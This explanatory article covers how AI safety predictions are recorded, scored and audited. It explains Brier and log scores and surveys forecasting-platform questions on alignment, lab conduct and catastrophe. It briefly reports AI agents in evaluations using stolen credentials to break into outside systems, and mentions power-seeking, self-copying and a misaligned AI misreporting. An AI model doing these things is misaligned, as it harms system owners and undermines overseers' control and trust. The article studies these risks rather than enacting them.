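# Public prediction records and the later checking of AI safety claims

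## What must a prediction contain before anyone can check it?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of what its researchers write is about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave, how likely a disaster is, and whether anyone will solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some of these claims were put on record in advance. A registered forecast is a prediction published or lodged with a date before the outcome was known, in a form that nobody can change unnoticed. A prediction log is a list of dated predictions, with or without their outcomes. A forecast audit is a later check of a set of predictions against what happened, using a stated method. People were checking forecasts before AI existed. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about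 how to verify weather forecasts when *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score.

An AI safety claim is any statement about AI whose truth bears on how much harm AI will do. Some claims concern capability. In AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, the median respondent expected the best AI system to score 62% on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best score was 82%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Other claims concern model behaviour. A typical example is *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), a question on Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people give probabilities for future events. On this question, 29 forecasters gave a 5% chance that such access to another computer system would be reported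 before 2025, and it resolved No.

A prediction about research progress might be that by July 2027 a leading AI company will publish a method that detects deception from a model's internal activity, with a stated accuracy, on kinds of deception absent from the method's training data. In a question about catastrophe, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether such a disaster would occur by the end of 2024 and be widely blamed on a cyberattack by AI. The community estimated a 1% chance, and the question resolved No.

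### The parts of a checkable record

A complete record of the claim about unauthorised access has six parts: the event, a deadline, a probability, the resolution criteria (the written test that decides whether the forecast came true), a resolver (the person, platform or body that applies the test) and proof of when the forecasters made their forecasts. Any of these can be missing, and the harm depends on which one is.

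A prediction that names no definite event is a loose claim, such as "AI will become a security threat". Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest asking whether a genuine clairvoyant, given the question, could say definitively whether it happened, a test they credit to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. One of their examples of a question that does not clearly pass is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, because it is unclear how to define such a goal or tell it from another. Forecasters can fix a loose claim by operationalising it, which means replacing it with a measurable event and a date. The access question only partly operationalises the worry about AI systems that act on goals of their own, because a system could have such goals and never break into anything.

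The deadline matters because the same sentence can be false in one year and true in another. By the end of 2024 Metaculus had found no qualifying report. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts that a model used stolen credentials, among other means, to solve an internal test challenge, and that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and identified three incidents of unauthorised access to outside infrastructure. Someone who had written "AI systems will break into other people's computers" with no date could claim full credit in 2026, but the prediction could not have been marked wrong in 2024 or any other year.

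A record may also contain several dates that readers confuse. The closing date is the last day for predictions, but the period the claim covers may end years later. On Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, a play-money market on a "before 2033" version of the claim, a user asked why the market closed in 2030 and was told that this matched the closing date on Metaculus.

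A prediction must include a numerical probability. Without one, "an AI system may gain unauthorised access" is consistent with that happening or not happening. "Unlikely" is little better, because one reader may take it to mean 5% and another 30%, so nobody can say afterwards how wrong the prediction was.

The wording of the resolution criteria decides the hard cases. After the Hugging Face break-in, people disagreed about whether the agent had simply done what it was told. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called it "definitely rogue" in Scientific American, since an instruction to solve a task had turned into something clearly unintended. Whether the agent acted "independently" depends on what the word means, which the headline doesn't define. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* has stricter criteria. The system must be in real-world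 use rather than a laboratory demonstration, act on its own initiative, and reach something that its owners restrict because misuse could cause serious harm. An agent that breaks out of a test might satisfy the headline but not these criteria. For the same reason, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators confirm that a headline is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria beneath it.

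People tend not to notice that a prediction lacks a resolver until the deadline. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish of cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, nobody could say with confidence what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide afterward. Without a resolver for the access claim, OpenAI, its critics and the original forecasters could each announce a different verdict.

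At Metaculus, only administrators decide how a question resolves, and they normally reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This limits their workload but favours claims that a public source can settle quickly, which many safety claims are not. For those, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" that would give a subjective judgement. The people who resolve questions can also have a stake in the results. Eli Lifland decided the resolutions and chose the scoring method for the AI Digest survey, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

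Proof of when a prediction was made shows how much the forecasters already knew. The access question opened on 9 December 2024 and closed the next day, so their 5% covered about three weeks. Somebody who saw only "5% before 2025" might think the forecast was made years ahead, when a correct answer would have been much more informative. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform scores exact timestamped predictions. Metaculus also discourages changes to a question after it opens and typically notes them in the text. Somebody who publishes a prediction on an ordinary web page can change a number without disclosing it, and readers can't check the original unless somebody else kept a copy.

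Even a question with a complete record can be annulled, which means the resolver closes it without an outcome because its criteria no longer apply. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They generated 1,499 questions with AI agents. A human expert checked 100 of them, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and judged that three needed annulment. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. Naming a fall-back source in the criteria would guard against some of these failures.

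### Scoring a single forecast

Once a question has resolved, the checker can turn the probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Older figures may use Brier's original formula, which sums the squared errors over every possible outcome. With two outcomes, this doubles the modern score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and the same 80% forecast would score 0.08 or 1.28.

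The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, an 80% forecast scores ln(0.8) = −0.22 if the event happens and ln(0.2) = −1.61 if it does not. Platforms rescale the log score differently. For a yes-or-no question, the Metaculus "Baseline" version is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores +100.

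| Forecast | Brier, true / false | Natural log, true / false | Metaculus Baseline, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | −0.69 / −0.69 | 0 / 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 / 0.64 | −0.22 / −1.61 | +68 / −132 |
| 99% | 0.0001 / 0.98 | −0.01 / −4.61 | +99 / −564 |

The Brier score and the log score diverge for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 99.9% instead of 99% scores only slightly worse on the Brier score (0.998 against 0.980), but the log score drops from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus prefers log scores partly for this sensitivity below 10% and above 90%. Forecasts of catastrophe often fall in those ranges, so the choice of score can determine how badly a forecaster scores after confidently denying a disaster that then happens.

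Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper score as one on which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

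The first term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so any exaggeration or hedging makes the expected score worse. Some intuitive rules lack this property. If forecasters scored the probability they gave to the actual outcome, then when predicting whether a fair die will land on six, they would score higher on average by saying 5% than the true 17%.

Honest forecasting cannot remove the second term, *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.16 for an event with a true chance of 80% and 0.25 for a coin flip. A mediocre score may therefore come from hard questions rather than bad judgement, and Gneiting and Raftery accept a direct comparison of two forecasters' scores only when both answered the same questions. Base rates also affect scores. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so someone who answered 30% to all of them would score about 0.21 without knowing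 anything about the individual questions.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, the checker groups forecasts by their probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. Brier published an early table that did this for 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters had said 80% or more, it rained about half the time, and they could have improved by being less confident.

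One forecast cannot show calibration. A single 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, but the observed frequency is then either 100% or 0%, and neither is much evidence of calibration. A forecaster whose "80%" events happen 60% of the time would still see most of them happen. Bosse and colleagues explain that each question supplies one draw from a distribution that nobody observes, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. Metaculus could neither establish nor rule out perfect calibration from 64 resolved questions about AI. The 5% forecast on the access question, which resolved No, earned a Baseline score of 93 out of a possible 100, but that score is almost no evidence of whether those 29 people would judge the next such question well.

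A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who forecasts the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. These forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of the forecast on particular outcomes.

### Forecasts, goals, warnings, scenarios and conditional claims

A forecast gives a probability for an event, and the outcome counts for or against the forecast. Many statements that people later quote as predictions were never forecasts.

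A goal is something a person intends to achieve, and they can sincerely adopt it while giving it a 30% chance of success. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a target of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. Missing that target would show a failure to deliver, but it wouldn't show whether he had misjudged the odds.

A warning implies that something will happen unless people act to prevent it. If a researcher warns that AI agents will escape their test environments, and laboratories respond with better isolation, the absence of escapes does not refute the warning. An escape would not make the warning a successful forecast either. After the events of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology chose a title that reads as a claim to have predicted them. How much credit that claim deserves depends on what the earlier documents stated, by what date and with what probability.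 Metaculus tries to avoid this problem by not asking questions where the forecast itself could cause or prevent the event. That is sensible for scoring, but it excludes some of the predictions that people most hope will influence events.

A scenario describes one path in detail, and each added detail makes that exact path less likely, even as the story becomes more convincing. *AI 2027* is a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress that Lifland co-wrote. A reader who marks each of its episodes right or wrong needs to know which ones its authors would have bet on separately. Surveys can also blur the difference between a scenario and a prediction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a question that made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option for "none of these". An answer to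 such a question may show only which scenario the respondent found least wrong.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Three-quarters of respondents in the AI Digest survey gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Nobody can score these forecasts unless such machines are built. The unconditional probability can be much smaller. For example, if an event has a 50% chance of happening and would then carry a 20% chance of disaster, it adds only 10 percentage points to the overall chance of disaster.

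Conditional forecasts can still help people choose nearer-term questions. A crux question is a near-term question whose answer would change the views of two people who disagree about a larger claim. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the questions that AI experts found most informative about catastrophic risk. One became a question on Manifold, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*

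### Where the records are

Questions on forecasting platforms come closest to containing everything a checkable prediction needs, because the platform sets the format, keeps the timestamps and names the resolver. Panels and surveys put the same questions to a chosen group of people. The Forecasting Research Institute launched one such panel in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on its first three waves, which covered AI progress in general, AI in scientific discovery, and adoption. It compares experts with "superforecasters", most of whom earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. A panel lets researchers compare groups, but its accuracy on distant questions remains unknown until those questions can be resolved.

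Research agendas set out the problems a group means to work on, so a checker has to separate any predictions from statements of purpose. Dated posts and bets come from individuals or small teams, who choose their own wording and often judge their own results. The State of AI Report, for example, publishes predictions every year and later marks each a hit, a partial or a miss. One prediction for 2025–26 was that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. AI risks did reach the UN Security Council in September 2026, but the report's editors could not establish that an attack had prompted an emergency debate, so they marked the prediction "partial". That mark is fair, but it cannot be used in a Brier score, which needs a stated probability and an outcome of either 1 or 0.

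## What have forecasting platforms asked about AI alignment?

The most direct alignment question is Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The "weak" version only has to meet four criteria, including passing a text-based Turing test, in which the machine must pass for a person in conversation.

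*AI safety and timelines*, an essay entered in a Metaculus contest in April 2022, explains how the question works. The control problem includes alignment, but also other ways of keeping an AI system safe, such as restricting what it can do. The solution has to come before AGI, so the question resolves No if researchers find one after AGI but before the first superintelligent AI. The essay says this rule hardly matters, because forecasters then expected only about six months between the two. In October 2026, however, the median Metaculus forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28.1 months. Somebody could solve the problem in that time, arguably soon enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and the question would still resolve No.

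The community gave a 10% chance of a solution in April 2022. By December 2024 the median of 212 forecasters was 1%, and the mean was 4.5%, so a minority were much more hopeful than the rest. A shorter deadline could explain much of the fall. In April 2022 the median date for weak AGI was 2037, and by October 2026 it was September 2027. A 10% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 0.7% a year, or about 2% if three years remain. A forecaster could therefore cut the estimate from 10% to 2% without becoming more pessimistic about alignment research.

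Metaculus administrators decide the outcome, as they do for every question on the platform. A No would be easy to judge, since it only requires weak AGI to arrive first. The platform's question on "weakly general AI" was still open in October 2026. A Yes would be much harder to judge. The essay describes it as the problem being "considered solved" or "credibly solved", and there is no agreed test for either, so the administrators would have to decide whose opinion counts.

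### Questions about what people say

A question writer can avoid that judgement by asking about a public statement instead. NMorrison (2023), in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, asked whether the company would claim by 30 June 2027 to have solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The question opened in July 2023, and Metaculus plans to resolve it on 15 July 2027. By June 2026, 218 people had made forecasts, and the community gave a 1% chance. An announcement is easier to check than a solution, but it is weak evidence of one. OpenAI could be wrong, and if another company solved the problem, the question would still resolve No.

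Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) concerns the share of surveyed experts who will call the alignment techniques of that time sufficient. Asking independent experts avoids relying on one company's view of its own work. The question opened on 23 January 2025, closes on 1 January 2030 and should resolve two weeks later. A median forecast of 40% means that forecasters expect about 40% of the experts to say yes, not that there is a 40% chance that alignment techniques will be good enough.

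The median has moved a lot. It was 23.6% in January 2025 (14 forecasters), 29.8% in March (25), 30.6% in July (33), 40.6% in September (35) and 19.8% in June 2026 (37). Some earlier forecasters may also have changed their answers, and with so few people, a handful of revisions can move the median by ten points. The middle half of the July 2025 forecast ran from 15.8% to 51.5%, which includes both later medians, so neither the rise to 40.6% nor the fall to 19.8% is strong evidence that expectations about alignment changed.

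The question can be resolved only if someone runs the survey, and the answer will also depend on who takes part. People who work on alignment often chose the field because they think the problem is hard and unsolved, so a survey limited to them may give a lower figure than one that includes engineers at AI companies. "Sufficient" is also ambiguous, since techniques that work on the systems of 2029 could fail on more capable ones.

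On Manifold, users write their own markets and usually resolve them too, which allows looser questions. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* is about whether leading AI researchers and leading AIs will say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. The market resolves one year after a Metaculus question on the date of AGI, or as "N/A" if no AGI arrives by 2050. Traders gave it a 35% chance. Its creator plans to resolve it by asking three leading AI systems, with a threshold of 90% agreement among leading AI developers. AI systems are a poor choice of resolver for this subject, because a misaligned one might have its own reasons to report that AI development is under control.

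The creator of Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously*, a market due at the end of 2026, warned traders that the question was "very subjective". The creator expected that a Yes would require the major AI companies to openly acknowledge, as a central concern, that AI could threaten human existence. Traders put the chance at 23%, which was a forecast of both how the companies would behave and how the creator would judge that behavior.

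### Questions about what companies do

Actions leave a public record, so questions about them are easier to resolve. Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* has separate parts for 2026, 2030 and 2036. Forecasters at one point gave the 2026 part a 50% chance of resolving Yes. By September 2025 they gave it 64%, and by June 2026 it had resolved Yes. The 64% forecast has a Brier score of 0.13.

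How alarming the Yes is depends heavily on the definition of "leading". In the list of questions behind the series on lab safety teams, a leading lab is any that has, in the past two years, done a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever, so a lab could qualify with one-hundredth of the largest run's computing power. The question also doesn't measure the quality of safety work. A company with a safety team of three people who have no influence would count as having a safety team, while one that spreads safety work across all its teams might not. After the 2026 part resolved, the forecast for 2030 stood at 28%, down from 37% the previous September, so forecasters apparently did not expect the situation to last.

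Metaculus also has a question about OpenAI's "Assist Clause", a promise to stop competing with another developer and help it if that developer is close to building AGI safely. Forecasters gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would invoke the clause before 2026, and that part resolved No. In Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*, forecasters gave an 11% chance that every leading lab would be working with another on alignment or safety research on 1 January 2030. This forecast may be low more because one lab working alone is enough for a No than because forecasters are pessimistic about cooperation.

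Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) ran from March 2024 to January 2026 and covered 17 companies, with forecasts ranging from 50% for Google DeepMind to 1% for Baidu. An evaluation would count whether or not it found serious problems.

A question's exact wording can fail to capture the concern behind it. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause* copies a Metaculus question about pauses before 2026. For a yes resolution, at least one of the three companies had to announce that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size and cite safety as the reason. The pause could be any length, so a one-day pause would count if the company cited safety, while a year-long pause that it attributed to costs would not.

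Manifold's market on whether an AI system will be shut down for seeking power has a similar problem. It resolves Yes if credible sources report that developers tried to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it did something on a list of power-seeking behaviours. The list includes acquiring a large amount of computing power and taking control of a bank account on its own. A Yes resolution therefore depends on the developers noticing the behaviour and responding. If a system sought power and its developers never found out, the market would resolve No, although this case is more dangerous.

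A conditional question could in principle show what a company's action would achieve. Metaculus asked when AGI would arrive if three AI labs constrained their capabilities before 2026, and when it would arrive if they did not. The 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if the labs did so and in April 2028 if they did not. The labs did not, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and nobody can now check the estimate that restraint would delay AGI by about two years.

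### Questions about papers and about harm

Metaculus has also used published research as a measure of progress. One question is how many papers on AI safety, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) or explainability will appear on the preprint server arXiv from 2021 through 2026. The community estimate was 6,970, or about 1,160 a year, which is roughly twice the 560 that appeared in the year to January 2022.

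A count of papers measures effort roughly and progress less well. The 2022 essay pointed out that some safety researchers do not publish their work and that researchers' vocabulary changes. Forecasters expected less than twice as many papers over ten years as over the first five or so, which, taken literally, meant that the field would slow down. The essay called this implausible and suggested that future papers would probably use terms that the search would miss. A question about a specific result, such as a method that detects deception at a stated accuracy, would be more useful than either count.

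Other questions are about damage from AI rather than research. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* resolves Yes only if the event causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, and 135 forecasters gave it a median chance of 75%. An ordinary software fault in an automated system could be enough, so a Yes would show that AI can do serious harm, but not necessarily that anyone had failed to align a system's goals.

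For the worst harms, forecasters have to chain conditional questions together. In April 2022 the Metaculus community gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe this century, meaning the loss of at least a tenth of the human population within five years. It gave a 20% chance that such a catastrophe would be due to AI, and about a 67% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. The essay multiplied these:

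0.30 × 0.20 × 0.67 ≈ 0.04

This gives a 4% chance that AI causes near or total extinction this century. By June 2026 the second and third figures on Metaculus were 25% and 30%, so their product had fallen from about 13% to 7.5%. Neither of those forecasts can be scored unless a global catastrophe happens.

The Metaculus question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) closes in 2125. Forecasters put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029 and at 15% if it arrives between 2060 and 2099. The forecasts may be a useful record of what people believed in the 2020s, but today's forecasters are unlikely to live to see them scored, and an existential catastrophe could leave nobody to resolve the question.

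The table groups eleven of these questions by what their outcomes would measure. Forecaster numbers are the latest available, dated between December 2024 and June 2026.

| Measures | Event | Deadline | Resolver | Forecasters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Share of alignment experts who call techniques sufficient | Survey in 2029 | Metaculus | 37 | Open, median 19.8% |
| Expert opinion | Researchers and AIs agree on a plan for safe development | One year after AGI, if AGI arrives by 2050 | Market creator, using three AI systems | 10 | Open, 35% |
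| Act of a company | A leading lab has no internal safety team | 2026, 2030, 2036 | Metaculus | 41 | 2026: Yes; others open |
| Act of a company | OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | 30 June 2027 | Metaculus | 218 | Open, 1% |
| Act of a company | OpenAI invokes its Assist Clause | Start of 2026, 2031 | Metaculus | 29 | 2026: No; 2031 open, 8% |
| Act of a company | Every frontier lab collaborates with another on safety | 1 January 2030 | Metaculus | 51 | Open, 11% |
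| Act of a person | A Fields medalist has spent a year trying safety research | Start of 2026, 2030, 2036 | Metaculus | 24 | 2026: No; others open |
| Published result | Number of safety and interpretability papers | End of 2026 | Metaculus | – | Period still running |
| The property itself | Control problem solved | Before weak AGI | Metaculus | 212 | No weak AGI yet; 1% |
| The property itself | AI malfunction kills 100 people or costs $1 billion | Before 2032 | Metaculus | 135 | Open, 75% |
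| The property itself | A global catastrophe, if one occurs, is due to AI | This century | Metaculus | 468 | Open, 25% |

### Turning a scenario and a wish list into questions

The Fields medalist question came from a much longer list, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), which also proposed the "resolution council". Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned the research group Arb Research to identify questions that would improve the funder's understanding of future AI progress. Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin compiled the list and rated each question from one to three stars for importance. They tagged the three-star questions by how someone might best work on them, such as through a forecasting tournament, rough numerical estimates, longer research or better data. The tag "UF" marked those that looked like forecasting questions but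 might be impossible or too difficult to resolve.

One UF question was how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run at least ten times the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A council could announce an answer, but that answer would itself be a forecast. The list says this would rather defeat the point, because the council might know no more than the forecasters did.

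Another was how likely the first model of that size would be to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. That is a definite event, but its probability depends on how much safety work and regulation there is at the time. The authors offered two ways to handle this. Forecasters could assume a median scenario, which is easier to think about, although each of them would imagine a different one. Or they could add up all the scenarios:

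P(copying) = Σ P(scenario) × P(copying | scenario)

This version is better defined but harder to estimate. The same difficulty arises outside safety. The authors also put the UF tag on a question about how much the US government would spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. They admitted that the line between resolvable and unresolvable was "fairly arbitrary" and would depend on the platform, since Metaculus requires rigorous criteria and Manifold accepts almost anything. If only one platform could take the questions, they recommended Manifold.

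Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) has 20 questions on subjects including frontier models, lab safety teams and the EU's AI Act. It opened on 31 January 2024 and runs until 2048. Most of the questions build on Arb's list, and some were existing Metaculus questions that matched an item on it.

Metaculus' *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year trying AI* is typical of the questions that remain after this process. The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics, and the question tests whether alignment research is attracting exceptional people. The part for 2026 resolved No, and forecasters gave a 21% chance for 2030 and 49.9% for 2036. A mathematician's career is far easier to check than whether a model has copied itself, though self-copying is much closer to what safety researchers fear.

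Metaculus also turned the *AI 2027* scenario into questions. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, progress accelerates sharply, and worrying signs of misalignment appear as the systems become superintelligent. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of questions on the scenario's milestones, written with input from its authors. The announcement lists capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight as subjects, but not misalignment, which is what makes the scenario a warning. By July 2026 the series had 16 questions.

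Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* also doesn't test the scenario's account of misalignment, even if someone gets every item right. Traders gave a 70% chance that the scenario's fictional leading company would have a real counterpart with $45 billion in annual revenue, and a 9% chance that China's Communist Party would nationalise AI research. The creator reasonably promised to avoid questions that nobody could resolve accurately.

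### Are safety questions fewer, less popular and slower?

The 2022 essay criticized Metaculus for having few questions about safety research or about what might reduce the risks. Comparing the series that Metaculus puts together itself is a simple test of this criticism. *AI Safety* covers near-term risks and progress in reducing them, *AI Technical Benchmarks* covers scores on standard tests, and *AI Demonstrations* covers impressive real-world tasks.

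| Series | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | 48 | 48 |
| AI Technical Benchmarks | 66 | 62 |
| AI Demonstrations | 74 | 71 |

In July 2026 the two capability series had 133 questions in total, or 2.8 for every safety question. Counting the nine questions in a separate AI risk series as safety questions lowers the ratio to 2.3. The true ratio may differ, because a question can belong to several series or to none. The AI Safety series also covers risks that have little to do with alignment, so even fewer questions are about alignment. The AI Safety series was no larger after 18 months in which AI safety received much more public attention.

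Safety questions also tend to attract fewer forecasters. The nine Metaculus questions in the first table with a known number of forecasters have a median of 51. The median is 185 for nine questions about test scores, abilities or the arrival of general AI that were on Metaculus in June or October 2026, and the two on the arrival of general AI have 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. Neither group is a random sample, and their forecaster counts overlap considerably. Only 12 people had forecast when an AI would score above 130 on a new IQ test, while 468 had forecast whether AI would be responsible for a global catastrophe. Questions about dramatic events are popular in both groups. The safety questions with few forecasters are mostly the specific ones about labs and researchers, which are also the ones that resolve.

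The evidence on how quickly questions resolve is more mixed. In Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024), a student AI safety group at Harvard wrote questions about test scores that ran for less than ten months, while the question about the 2029 survey runs for five years and the one about an OpenAI announcement runs for four. But some capability questions are slow too. The "weakly general AI" question was already open in April 2022 and still had no answer in October 2026. How quickly a question resolves seems to depend more on what it measures than on whether it is about safety. Three of the eleven questions in the first table have a part that has resolved, and all three are about something a company or a person did. Nobody can yet score the table's forecasts about expert opinion or about whether alignment works.

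## How accurate were recorded AI forecasts once they came due?

Several groups have scored AI forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Most of those forecasts were about test scores, computing power, published papers or revenue, which are relatively easy to look up. The forecasters usually did better than guessing, but not always better than extending the existing trend. They underestimated test scores more often than they overestimated them.

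### Did Metaculus forecasters do better than guessing?

In July 2021 an analyst checked 64 AI questions that Metaculus had resolved. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Of the 64 questions, 41 were about whether a particular development would happen by a deadline. The forecasts implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. The gap may reflect one slow period rather than many separate errors, because whatever delays one AI result tends to delay others.

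In March 2023 another analysis gave Metaculus a Brier score of 0.237 on some of its AI questions, close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Metaculus replied with a review of all its resolved AI questions, which included 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 whose answer was a number or a date. (The two counts of 64 match by coincidence, since the 2021 sample also included numbers and dates.)

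| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Community Prediction is a time-weighted median of everyone's forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records, then moves the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for excessive caution. The scores for both are averages over the whole time a question was open, so a forecast that stood for two weeks counts twice as much as one that stood for a week.

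Metaculus denied that a score of 0.207 was as bad as a coin flip. Someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than 0.207 on any question where the true probability is between about 30% and 70%. To average 0.207, forecasters must have favored the correct outcome on a reasonable number of questions. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which every community forecast matched the true probability. The simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real score could have come from good forecasts on hard questions.

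This argument works against a forecaster who always answers 50%, but one who knows that most such questions resolve No is harder to beat. In the 2021 sample, 27% resolved Yes, and answering 27% every time would have scored 0.20. Nobody knew the exact figure in advance, but it was easy to guess that most questions would resolve No. If the 2023 questions had a similar mix of outcomes, the community's 0.207 shows little skill beyond knowing that most answers are No, while the 0.182 shows some.

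The results for numbers and dates are more convincing. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, treats one such forecast as many yes-or-no forecasts. If the question is how many papers researchers will publish, CRPS uses the Brier score to grade the probability the forecaster gave to a total below each possible threshold, then averages those scores. The community scored 0.096, while a forecaster who considered every value in the allowed range equally likely would have scored 0.172. Metaculus put the chance of so large a gap arising by luck at under 0.1%. On the worst of these questions the community was overconfident, and the Metaculus Prediction made the error worse by pushing the forecast towards the extremes.

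Open Philanthropy commissioned a separate tournament from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money and questions running from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Javier Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. He used a version of the log score that gives 0 to a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range. The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the numeric and date questions Metaculus had resolved. About 70% of the forecasts scored above 0.

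Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance. The gap between the scores of 0.701 and 2.17 may mean that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or that forecasters put less effort into these questions. In an earlier set, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 numeric AI questions. That suggests AI is not always so hard to forecast, but the set was small and its questions were different.

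Prieto also checked for bias. If forecasters are unbiased, the true answers should fall in the lower and upper halves of their predicted ranges about equally often, and likewise in each tenth. This held across all 69 questions taken together, but two opposite errors had cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and too much growth in computing power and the number of papers.

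Prieto doubted that all of these measures were relevant to AI progress. The questions on computing power partly concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The underestimate of benchmark results is more relevant, although most of the questions came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

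Forecasts were about as accurate on questions two years ahead as on those less than a year ahead, and no more accurate on questions with 100 forecasters than on those with 25. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic, with the true value more likely to be below the prediction's tenth percentile than between its tenth and fiftieth.

A much larger analysis, though not specific to AI, became available in October 2026. It covered about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. AI questions would make up only part of this set, so forecasts about AI could easily be poorly calibrated even if the set as a whole is well calibrated.

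### Who foresaw the rise in test scores?

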